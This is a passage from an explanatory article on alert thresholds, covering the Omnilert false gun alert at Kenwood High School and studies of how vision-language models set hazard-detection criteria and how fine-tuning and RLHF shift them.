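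The range shrinks as q, the cost of asking, rises, and it vanishes when q reaches C_M × C_FA / (C_M + C_FA), which is 9.9 here. Asking a worker to confirm a robot's three-second stop makes little sense, because the interruption is about as disruptive as the stop.

### A person who is wrong, slow or too trusting

Real people make mistakes. If the person confirms a share h of real hazards and wrongly confirms a share f of harmless cases, the limits become

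lower = (q + f × C_FA) / (h × C_M + f × C_FA)

upper = ((1 − f) × C_FA − q) / ((1 − f) × C_FA + (1 − h) × C_M)

The table applies the same costs to four different people.

| The person who checks | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|
| Always right, answers at once | 0.1% and 90% |
| Confirms 95% of real hazards and 10% of harmless cases | 0.2% and 14% |
| Always right, but a tenth of the harm happens during the wait | 0.1% and 8% |
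| Accepts half the alerts without looking, judges the rest like the person in the second row | 0.7% and 12% |

Even a small error rate lowers the upper limit greatly, because rejecting a real hazard carries a loss of 1,000. When p is 50%, acting at once has an expected loss of 5. Asking the person in the second row has an expected loss of 26.5, of which 25 comes from the real hazards she rejects. When a miss is this much worse than a false alarm, a careful but fallible person should check only the doubtful cases.

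Delay has a similar effect. If all the harm happens before the person can answer, as in most emergency braking, asking prevents no more harm than ignoring the hazard, and it also takes up the person's attention.

Asking a person to confirm alerts only adds delay and work if they accept every one. A person worn down by false alarms may also reject a real alert.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

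Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches footage from ordinary security cameras for visible guns. The public school district of Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced it in 2023. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the company's monitoring staff review any alert that meets a set threshold before forwarding it to the district.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's trained safety staff then do a second check, in which they validate or cancel each alert, and they notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

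On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. The district's statement gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
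| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local police precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police drew their guns on Allen, who had no weapon. Stanley (2025), in *Gun-Toting Police Swarm, Handcuff Young Black Man*, quotes Allen as saying that they made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. Allen said the police told him an AI detector had picked out a gun, and that they showed him the picture.

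### The inspector general's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and reported in November 2025. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the report attributes the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified object near his hip or pocket, rather than to the crisp bag itself. A company spokesperson had blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The cause matters to an engineer fixing the software, but the alarm was false under either explanation.

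The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could hide the cancellation text. She told them she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

The district told the investigators that it had trained administrators in person before activating the system, but it provided no attendance logs, so they couldn't verify this.

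The report also concludes that the software "did not show any bias", because it considers a moving object and not a person's race or gender. But a detector that never receives race as an input can still raise more false alarms for one group, for example if dark objects are harder to distinguish against dark skin or clothing. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would settle the question. Allen's grandfather still believes that racial bias played a part, and asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white.

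### What the students allege

Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, relates the complaint's version of the stop. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They handcuffed and searched all four, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

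The students allege unlawful searches, negligence and false imprisonment. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district did have a written procedure, so the court will probably have to consider whether the procedure was adequate and whether staff knew it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

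The complaint also alleges that the software gave the image a 90% probability of showing a gun. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required police notification. Unless most of those alerts had much lower scores, 90% can't have been a well-calibrated probability. A score that high gives a reviewer a strong reason to defer to the software, even though the score may be misleading.

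The students' lawyers say that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. The inspector general's figure doesn't quite support that, because some alerts that didn't need a police response showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. The district said that the inspector general's report confirmed its account, and promised to adopt the recommendations. Both responded before the lawsuit.

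### Which link failed

The software made the first error. According to the complaint, Omnilert's reviewers made the second when they forwarded the alert. The district's safety staff corrected both errors within two minutes, but the cancelled alert continued to circulate as if it were live, and this later failure brought the police.

Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote a week after the incident that people should have been in the loop before the police set out, but several people had already looked at the image and rejected it. The district's procedure required safety staff to confirm an alert before anyone called the police, but it also sent the unconfirmed alert to people who could call the police themselves. In practice, the safety staff's decision was a veto that worked only if every recipient noticed it.

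Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Suppose that each alert goes to a dozen people, and that each of them overlooks one cancellation in 10,000 and calls for help. Over 3,000 cancelled alerts, even people this reliable would make three or four false calls. The same arithmetic applies to an industrial trip that any one of a dozen sensors can set off.

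The resource officer, the precinct and the responding officers could each have checked the alert's status, but nobody did in time. By the time the alert reached the first officer, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds like something a witness saw.

Omnilert's defence is only partly convincing. Its system did detect a possible threat and send it to people for review, and they rejected it. But the inspector general found that the design of the notifications could lead a user to miss a cancellation, which is a defect in the checking process.

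Training is the weaker remedy because it relies on each recipient remembering the procedure under stress. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees them in the same format. In Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers propose that the police dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending anyone. These changes would have addressed the failure at Kenwood most directly, because they would have worked even if the principal had missed the message.

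Checking an alert first delays the response when the gun is real. At Kenwood, the review took about two minutes, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. A district could avoid the two-minute delay by sending officers at once and recalling them if reviewers cancel the alert, but this works only if the cancellation reliably reaches the officers.

### Seven thousand cameras

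The district says that the software watches more than 7,000 cameras, while The Banner gives the inspector general's figure as 9,500. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. The example below takes 7,000 cameras and the 96% from these accounts. Everything else is an assumption:

- Each camera wrongly flags something once in 100 days.
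- Five real guns a year come into a camera's view, and the software flags four of them.
- The company's reviewers forward 95% of the real guns that the software flags.
- District staff validate 95% of the real guns they see and cancel 199 of every 200 false alerts.

| Stage | False alerts per year | Real guns per year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags an object | 25,550 | 4 | 0.02% |
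| Company forwards the alert | about 1,020 | 3.8 | 0.4% |
| District calls the police | about 5 | 3.6 | 41% |

Each camera goes more than three months between flags, yet the company's reviewers see about 6,400 false flags for every real gun. The two human checks raise precision about 2,600-fold, but more than half of the police calls are still false. If one in 1,000 cancelled alerts still reaches the police, as one did at Kenwood, that adds one false call a year to the existing five.

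A stricter threshold would reduce the false calls further. If it cut false flags tenfold and the software then flagged three of the five guns instead of four, the district would make one false police call every two years, and the police would hear about 2.7 guns a year instead of 3.6. The more lenient threshold therefore produces about five extra false calls for each extra gun reported to the police. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how many of those guns anyone would have fired, which isn't part of the example.

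The example also gives a rough dollar value for q. The district allocated $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service, or about $22 for each flag reviewed at these assumed rates, which is small compared with the harm of an armed stop of a teenager.

### A detector on trial, and the guns found and missed

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested a different kind of detector and shut it off. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes the system, Wi-AI, which CurvePoint developed to find concealed weapons. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns associated with weapons. The system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs.

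The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, at which it could have made the detector its main security system. The superintendent said the result was "not near 95%". CurvePoint's chief executive blamed "environmental challenges" and said the school was a test site, not an operational deployment. The school will get its money back and remains open to further tests.

Even 95% accuracy would have been a poor target. If 1,500 students arrive each morning and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, staff must search 75 students before the first lesson. A detector that never raised an alarm would be more than 95% accurate on almost every school day. Hempfield did discover the problem during a trial, before it relied on the detector.

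Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that an AI detection system in one school district identified six real firearms. Julian Jones, a Baltimore County councilman, said officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes. Finding six guns is a substantial benefit if even one of them would have been used. But judging the threshold also requires the number of false alarms and missed guns over the same period.

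Human review can't catch a gun that the software never flags. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school had Omnilert's software. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* describes a lawsuit by a survivor, Antonyous Henin, over the system's alleged failure. He argues that the company didn't adequately disclose how much detection depended on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has established these claims either.

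Omnilert therefore faces one lawsuit over a false alarm and another over a miss. No threshold would have helped at Antioch if no camera could see the gun. If a camera had a poor view of it, a lower threshold might have helped, but it would also have produced more false alarms like the one at Kenwood.

### Who pays for each error

A single false alarm can harm several students. According to the complaint, the Kenwood alert led to four searches, including three of boys who were only near the student in the picture. Allen went into therapy, and a month later his grandfather said Allen still avoided the benches where it happened.

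The harm also depends on who the student is and how he reacts. Stanley calls the stop life-threatening for a young Black man, given the record of police shootings. The same false alarm could have led to a death if a frightened student had run. According to the complaint, one officer thanked the boys "for not running away, that would have been a real problem".

When police respond to a false alert, most of the harm falls on people other than the person who decided to call them. But a principal who ignores a real alert may have to live with a student's death. Principals therefore have an incentive to call even when they doubt the alert.

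Underestimating the harm of an armed stop narrows the range in which the three-way rule has the system ask a person. With the fallible person from the second row of the earlier table and the harm of a false alarm set at 10, the system should ask when the probability that the detection is correct is between 0.2% and 14%. If the true harm is 100, it should ask between 1.1% and 64%. A district that used 10 would then send police without asking at probabilities between 14% and 64%, when a person should have checked first.

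The four students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Damages would make the institutions that can prevent the next false alarm pay for some of the harm caused by this one. If the system missed a gun, federal law might limit what Omnilert had to pay. The Kansas City Defender reports that the company holds a designation under the SAFETY Act, which limits the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology. The limit applies only to claims arising from an act of terrorism, so it is unlikely to cover a police stop over a bag of crisps.

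## Where AI models that judge images place their threshold

Someone chose the threshold at which Omnilert's software flags a gun, but usually nobody chose the threshold of a **vision-language model**, an AI model that takes images or video with text and answers in text. If a site manager shows the model a photograph and asks "Is this dangerous?", how much evidence it needs to answer yes depends on its training and the wording of the question.

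### Reading the threshold from an answer

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. If a question allows only the answers HAZARD and SAFE, the model's score for a picture is the log-odds of the two:

S = ln(probability of HAZARD / probability of SAFE)

When the software always picks the more likely word, it answers HAZARD if S is above 0, which corresponds to a probability above 50%. This is the probability of the word, not of an accident. If a model gives HAZARD a probability of 90% for almost any building site, a threshold of 0 flags almost every site. An engineer who can read the probabilities can choose another threshold.

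Some services return only the model's yes or no. An engineer can then show the model many hazardous and harmless pictures and calculate d′ and c from its answers. The formulas fail for a model that always says yes, because z(1) is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise the same animal in two photographs, avoids this by replacing a rate of x/n with (x + 0.5)/(n + 1).

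### Workers and excavators

An excavator's boom or bucket may hit a worker beside it, but a worker across the site is safe, so the hazard depends on where the worker and the excavator are, not just on whether both are in the picture. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether vision-language models take these positions into account.

Zhou digitally removed the workers from photographs of building sites, then made two versions of each photograph by pasting one worker back in, either near the excavator or far from it. After manual inspection, 355 matched pairs remained. The worker was typically about 0.8 excavator-sizes from the machine in the near version and 2.2 in the far version. Zhou then had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, classify whether the worker was close enough to be struck.

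| | Qwen | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Near scenes called hazardous | 85% | 100% |
| Far scenes called hazardous | 74% | 100% |
| Pairs in which the near scene scored higher | 79% | 73% |
| Average score of far scenes (b) | 0.68 | 8.03 |
| Average rise when the worker moves near (Δ) | 0.62 | 1.03 |

Qwen's answers give a d′ of only 0.37 and a criterion of −0.83. The worker's distance from the excavator made little difference to its false alarms. Even when the worker was at least 3.5 excavator-sizes away, Qwen classified 66% of the scenes as hazardous.

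Zhou describes the scores with a simple equation:

S = b + Δr + ε

Here r is 0 for a far worker and 1 for a near one, and ε is the variation from scene to scene. The **offset** b is the average score when the worker is far. The model classifies a far scene as SAFE only if b + ε is below 0. Qwen's offset is 0.68, so ε must be below −0.68, which happened in about a quarter of far scenes. InternVL's offset is nearly eight times the effect of moving the worker from far to near, so no far scene scored below 0.

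To find the source of the offset, Zhou also showed the models the same scenes with no worker. Qwen answered HAZARD for only 11% of these. Adding a worker far from the machine raised Qwen's score by 1.48 on average, and moving that worker into danger raised it by only another 0.62, so the worker's presence affected the score 2.4 times as much as the worker's position. For InternVL the ratio was 3.2, but its scores were so high that it answered HAZARD for every scene even without a worker, given just an excavator and a question about being struck.

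### A misplaced threshold and unused evidence

Both models failed even though their internal activity contained information about how far away the worker was. That information had little influence on their answers. Zhou tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict "near" or "far" from a model's internal activity. Given one near and one far scene from pairs not used in training, the probe ranked them correctly 82% of the time for Qwen and 91% for InternVL. The models' own hazard scores ranked them correctly only 68% and 63% of the time.

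A detector has a misplaced threshold when its scores separate hazards from harmless cases but the cut-off is in the wrong place. Moving the cut-off fixes this and takes almost no effort. A detector has **unused evidence** when its scores separate the cases poorly even though the model holds information that would separate them better. Fixing this requires changing how the model arrives at its score, because moving the cut-off doesn't improve the separation. Unused evidence and poor eyesight look the same from the outside because both produce a low d′, but a better camera helps only with poor eyesight.

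Zhou's repair used the probe as a gate. When the probe gave a probability below 25% that the worker was near, the software shifted Qwen's internal state, just before the answer, away from a direction associated with high hazard scores for far scenes. The table compares this with simply moving the threshold. (The share of safe scenes cleared is what medical papers call specificity.)

| | Hazards caught | Safe scenes cleared |
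|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unchanged | 86% | 22% |
| Threshold moved | 78% | 36% |
| Gated correction | 78% | 58% |

At the same hit rate, the gated correction cleared 58% of safe scenes instead of 36%, and d′, calculated with the usual formula, rose from about 0.4 to 0.9. Applying the same shift to every scene had roughly the same effect as moving the threshold, so the improvement came from using the distance information, not from making the model more reluctant to report a hazard. Zhou also switched off individual parts of the models and found none whose removal cleared the far scenes without missing hazards.

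Qwen has a misplaced threshold and also leaves evidence unused. The average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe scenes cleared is 54% for the unchanged model, 65% with the best possible threshold and 75% for the probe alone. Moving the threshold would thus close about half of the gap between the model and the probe. For InternVL, the best threshold would reach only about 60%, against 83% for the probe, so unused evidence is the larger problem. The gated correction changed none of InternVL's answers because the shifts Zhou tried were too small to overcome an offset of 8.

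The evidence for this diagnosis is much weaker for unedited photographs. Zhou tested Qwen on 140 of them, all showing workers and an excavator, half with a worker in the danger zone. Qwen caught 93% of the hazards but cleared only 11% of the safe scenes. The probe did no better than chance. It was trained on tidy scenes with a single upright worker, so it may have missed distance information that Qwen encodes differently in cluttered ones. But nobody has shown that Qwen encodes unused distance information for real photographs, so the repair isn't ready for a building site yet. A separate program that measures the distance, like the position rule in the robot-arm system, seems safer.

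### Portraits, real and generated

The clearest case of a misplaced threshold comes from a task with no physical danger. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 198 portraits, a third of them real photographs and the rest AI-generated versions of the same people. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,667 adults who had judged portraits from the same set. The "hazard" here is an AI-generated image, so a negative criterion means a tendency to call a picture fake.

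| Observer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in their 20s | 2.33 | near 0 |
| claude-fable-5 | 3.41 | −0.97 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 3.13 | +0.44 |

Both models separate real from generated faces better than young adults do. Yet claude-fable-5 scored 88.6% when real and generated images had equal weight, about the same as people in their twenties (88.5%). It caught all 132 generated portraits but also called 23% of the real photographs fake. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, it would have scored about 96%. (The exact figures depend on the correction for extreme rates, because d′ has no measurable upper limit when a model misses nothing.) gpt-5.6-sol was less biased toward answering "fake", so it lost less accuracy and scored 92.8%.

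Across all 19 models, the criterion ranged from −1.10 for claude-opus-4.8, which classified 87% of the images as fake, to +1.45 for llama-4-maverick, which classified nearly all of them as real. Claude-sonnet-4.6, from the same maker as claude-opus-4.8, was close to balanced. A buyer therefore can't infer a model's threshold from its brand or capability.

Kim and colleagues stress that people, unlike the models, stay close to neutral at every age. The comparison makes individual people look somewhat more neutral than they are, because the human figures are averages over many participants, and one person's suspicion can cancel another's trust. Each model is measured on its own, so its bias is not averaged out in this way.

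The models' answers were also unstable. The researchers ran the test six times, each time with a different set of four labelled portraits as examples. About a quarter of the answers changed at least once, partly because of random variation between runs. Anyone who measures a model's criterion should therefore use the exact instructions and examples that the finished system will contain.

### Harmless scenes that look like emergencies

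In 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul answered calls about fires that turned out to be fireplace videos on high-definition screens. In *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) tested whether vision-language models make similar mistakes. They generated 100 pairs of images, each showing an emergency and a harmless lookalike, such as a person who needs resuscitation and a class practising on a mannequin. The 17 models caught 70 to 100% of the emergencies but called 31 to 96% of the lookalikes dangerous.

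The table shows four of them. The false-alarm rates follow from the precision and hit rates that the paper reports, and d′ and c follow from the hit and false-alarm rates.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 54% | 2.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 55% | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 66% | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 80% | 31% | 1.3 | −0.2 |

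(The paper's text gives GPT-4o's false-alarm rate as 38%, which doesn't fit its precision of 64.5%.) These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

GPT-4o performs almost exactly like the d′ = 2 camera with its criterion at −1. If one scene in 1,000 is an emergency, this lenient setting minimises expected cost only when a miss is about 8,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Choi and colleagues put the cost of a needless emergency call-out at $1,000 to $2,500, so a miss would have to cost at least $8 million. That figure might be reasonable if every missed emergency killed someone, but the test also includes minor accidents such as a child's burn from a kettle.

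In 88 to 98% of the errors, the model had identified the objects correctly but exaggerated the danger. One model, given an image of people harvesting carrots, warned that the soil might collapse and bury someone. This resembles the excavator result, but only an examination of the models' internals could show whether they held evidence that they failed to use.

Telling the models to choose "Dangerous" only for a clear and immediate risk reduced false alarms but increased misses. False alarms still outnumbered misses at the threshold that maximised F1, a score that combines precision with the hit rate. The researchers take this to mean that adjusting the threshold isn't enough, but the result is weak evidence for that because F1 doesn't count correct rejections and so favours lenient thresholds in any case.

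The real photographs in the study gave similar results, although there were only 25 pairs. Four models caught 88 to 100% of the emergencies, and 57 to 68% of their alarms were correct.

One possible cause is that models treat anything unusual as dangerous. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) labelled 610 images separately for whether they were hazardous and whether they contained something out of place. For example, a red costume is out of place at an accident scene, and a rescuer might mistake it for blood. The models often confused hazards and anomalies.

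Changing the prompt mostly moved the criterion. When GPT-4.1 worked through questions about hazards and oddities before answering, it caught 97% of hazards with a precision of 71%. When it was given four labelled examples instead, it caught 90% with a precision of 80%. The study used equal numbers of images from each class, so these figures imply that the criterion (c) moved from about −0.8 to −0.3 while sensitivity (d′) stayed close to 2.

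### The pull of "yes"

Vision-language models often answer "yes" whatever the picture shows, a tendency called **yes-bias**. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) measured it with pairs of questions, one whose correct answer was yes and one whose correct answer was no. On three of six test sets, the open model LLaVA-1.5 answered yes more than 90% of the time, although yes was correct only about half the time.

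If a model is biased towards answering yes, its threshold depends on the wording of the question. It will raise false alarms if asked "Is this dangerous?" and miss hazards if asked "Is this safe?" A developer can easily detect this bias by asking both questions about the same pictures.

Chan and colleagues trace part of the bias to attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of the input affects the answer. A large share goes to the fixed text before the image, most of which carries no useful information. When the researchers moved this attention to the image and the question in the last quarter of the network's layers, yes-bias fell sharply, and on one test set the share of pairs with both answers correct more than doubled. Moving attention to the question helped more than moving it to the image, so the bias isn't only due to too little attention to the image. Most of these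 experiments used older LLaVA models. On one of the six test sets, which includes tasks such as recognising landmarks, the change reduced yes answers without improving accuracy, perhaps because an overall impression of the picture is often enough for such tasks.

Studies of text-only models suggest that they don't always lean towards yes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found no systematic tendency to agree. In English, rewording a neutral choice between A and B as a yes/no question produced more answers equivalent to no. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates a model's verdict from two biases that also affect its yes/no answers, a preference for a particular word and a preference for whichever option comes first. Ten leading models showed different mixtures of these biases.

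The excavator and emergency tests didn't use yes-or-no questions, so a bias toward answering "yes" can't explain their false alarms. The order of the options might explain some of the false alarms in the emergency test, where "Dangerous" was option A. In *Represented but misread* (2026), text models judged whether an AI had written a passage, and reversing the order of the answers moved the criterion by 0.78 on average.

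In the same study, telling the models that 80% of passages were AI-written, rather than 20%, moved the criterion by an average of 1.19 and barely changed d′. A good detector should adjust its criterion to the base rate, so stating the base rate in the prompt is worth trying. But in a third of the comparisons, changing the stated rate had no effect because the model gave nearly every passage the same answer either way.

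### Warnings on live video

*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models warn of danger at the right time and identify it correctly, using 481 videos that lead to an accident and 259 in which nothing goes wrong. Every 0.3 seconds, a model received the latest three seconds of video and its own notes on what came before, then chose whether to warn. Its first warning counted as a full success only if it came after the danger became visible, came at least a second before the accident, and named the right danger.

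None of the 13 models did this in more than 20% of the accident videos. Those that succeeded more often tended to raise false alarms in more of the safe videos (correlation 0.64). Warning more readily mostly replaced misses with warnings that came too early, and the share of correctly timed first warnings stayed between 9% and 31%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in their thresholds. The correlation of 0.64 supports this only in part, since it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The models may also have different ROC curves. A stricter test would vary the threshold of a single model.

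Claude Opus 4.7 issued an average of 38.9 false warnings per ordinary driving clip, warning in about a third of its checks. The clips average 36 seconds, so this amounts to almost 3,900 false warnings per hour of uneventful driving. Many of them probably concerned the same car or pedestrian, but a driver would still have switched the system off within minutes.

The same model did much better on home and surveillance footage than on dashcam footage. Its first warning was correctly timed in 56% of the accident videos, compared with 6% for dashcams, and it raised a false alarm in 23% of the safe videos, compared with 82%. The researchers suggest that dangers at home, such as a fire or a person falling, usually look strange, while traffic looks much the same just before a crash as at any other time. If they are right, the main problem on the road is low discriminability, meaning the model has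 trouble telling dangerous scenes from safe ones, and no threshold will make such a model a useful driving monitor.

The timing rule may be a little harsh. When the start of a danger was unclear, the annotators chose the later moment, so some of the "early" warnings could have been sensible caution. That doesn't excuse the warnings in the safe videos, because reviewers had removed any clip with even a slight hazard. The models' speed is also an obstacle, since even the fastest typically took 3.5 seconds to answer, and a car at 108 km/h travels 105 metres in that time.

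### From answers to actions

Most of these tests ask a model to describe a scene, and its answer triggers no action. A model that readily writes "HAZARD" might still be slow to stop a machine, or the reverse, so a threshold measured with questions may not apply to a system that acts.

The nearest evidence about actions comes from vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce robot movements. Vo and Phung (2026), in *Beyond Behaviour*, showed three such models videos of household robots causing harm, for example by starting a kitchen fire. Activity in the parts that process images and language changed most sharply when the harm became visible. But in most settings, the first movement the models then produced brought the robot's gripper closer to the danger.

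These results are too weak to establish that the models underreacted, in contrast to their overreaction in the question tests, or that they again left evidence unused, though it looks that way. Much of the internal change came from movement in the video, which increases when something falls or catches fire. The models were told only to complete the household task, and the danger was often where the task was. Vo and Phung also didn't compare the models' movements with those in calm scenes, so they couldn't tell whether the danger affected the movements at all.

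The false-alarm rates in the question tests don't predict how often a deployed system would raise a false alarm. The excavator and emergency studies deliberately used harmless scenes that resemble hazards, and most real footage is easier. But hazards made up about half of their images and are far rarer in real footage, so precision would be lower at the same error rates. The tests also gave the models no information about how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do, so no model could have worked out where its threshold belonged.

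## How fine-tuning and RLHF move the threshold

A language model gets its general abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text, often with images. Post-training is all later training. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. Both can change how readily a model reports a hazard, even if nobody intended that.

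### The share of hazards in the training examples

Fine-tuning can cause the same error as calibrating a camera on footage with too many hazards. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on pictures of which half show a hazard, then uses it on a site where 1% of scenes are hazardous. In log-odds, the correction is a simple subtraction:

correct score = model's score + ln(1/99) = model's score − 4.6

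Every score is too high by the same 4.6, so the ranking of the pictures does not change, and neither does d′. But when the model gives a probability of 50%, the true probability is 1%, and when it gives 90%, the true probability is about 8%.

Whether this does harm depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A system that acts at the model's "50%" acts at a true 1%, which is the right p* if a miss is 99 times as bad. With a balanced training set, a 50% cut-off is therefore right when the ratio of these harms equals the odds against a hazard. A ratio of 99 may suit a robot arm on this site, but on a site where one scene in 10,000 is hazardous, the same model and cut-off would be right only if a miss were 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

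An unbalanced training mix may also explain why many vision-language models lean towards "yes". *CAST* (2026), a paper on models that report objects that aren't in the picture, cites earlier researchers who blame fine-tuning data in which most instructions have a positive answer. Models also nearly always say yes when asked whether a picture shows an optical illusion, even when someone has altered the picture so that the illusion no longer works. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) suggests a similar cause for this error.

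Retraining the same model on a balanced mix would test these explanations. Chan and colleagues reduced yes-bias by redirecting attention inside the model, but fine-tuning may have produced the original attention pattern, so both explanations could be true.

The *CAST* paper's remedy, which uses captions to steer the model's attention, mostly moved the criterion. With the remedy, the open model LLaVA-1.5 detected 85% of the objects that were present, down from 91%, and reported 8% of those that weren't, down from 18%. The criterion c rose from about −0.2 to +0.2, while d′ rose only from 2.2 to 2.4. At the new hit rate, a stricter criterion alone would have cut false alarms to about 12%, so the shift in criterion accounts for more than half of the drop.

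### What the reward punishes

Suppose raters deduct m points when a model misses a hazard and f points when it raises a false alarm. The model then earns more on average by warning when the probability p of a hazard satisfies

p > f / (f + m)

This is the formula for p* with the raters' penalties in place of the harm each error actually does. If raters punish a miss nine times as hard as a false alarm, the model is penalized least when it warns above 10%, whatever it is later used for. That threshold is too high for a robot arm that should stop at 1%, and too low for the device in the defibrillator example, which should shock at 20%.

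Raters seldom write such penalties down, and they work in a different setting from the one where the system will act. A needless warning about a photograph wastes a few seconds of a rater's time, but on a building site it may stop a crane, so the raters' f would be too small. It could also be too large, because raters read many needless warnings and never see an accident.

RLHF usually also penalises a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy has the scores

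new score = old score + [p × m − (1 − p) × f] / β

The term in brackets is how many more points a warning earns than silence, on average. When β is small, this term dominates and the threshold ends up near f/(f + m). The larger β is, the closer the threshold stays to its old value.

The same equation shows how RLHF could move only the criterion. If raters give cautious answers an extra 0.1 points of reward regardless of what the picture shows, and β = 0.1, every score rises by 1. That multiplies the odds of a warning by 2.7 for both hazardous and harmless scenes. By comparison, moving the worker from a safe distance into danger in the excavator study raised Qwen's score by only 0.62. A small, uniform preference for caution among raters would therefore be enough to produce a bias like Qwen's, though nobody has shown that Qwen's bias came from its raters.

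### Penalties that cancel out

A reward can also fail to set the threshold its designer intended. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) studied models that may decline to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 90% when λ = 9.

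*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed putting the threshold in the instructions. The user tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. A hazard detector that followed this instruction could use a 1% threshold for a robot arm and a 20% threshold for a defibrillator without retraining.

An earlier attempt to train this behaviour produced a model that acted the same at every target. He et al. trace the failure to a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The method generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven answers out of ten are right and three are wrong, each right answer gets +0.65 and each wrong one −1.53, whether the penalty for a mistake was 1 point or 99. The size of the penalty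 affects these values only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

The consequence is worse for a detector that can answer only HAZARD or SAFE. Each training picture has one right answer, so a group contains at most two different rewards, and m and f cancel out completely. The threshold would then settle near 50%, however heavily the developer meant to punish misses.

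He and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on. Their four-billion-parameter model then adjusted to the accuracy target in its prompt. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the target. On a test of obscure facts, accuracy fell below the target by an average of 38 percentage points, so setting a target in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will meet it.

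### Confidence after reinforcement learning

A threshold on probability works only if the probabilities are roughly right. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but the match was clearly worse afterwards.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can have the same effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training on mathematics raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model was also very confident when it was wrong. The standard deviation of its confidence fell to about 0.03. When scores are this close together, a small error in placing the threshold changes a large share of the decisions.

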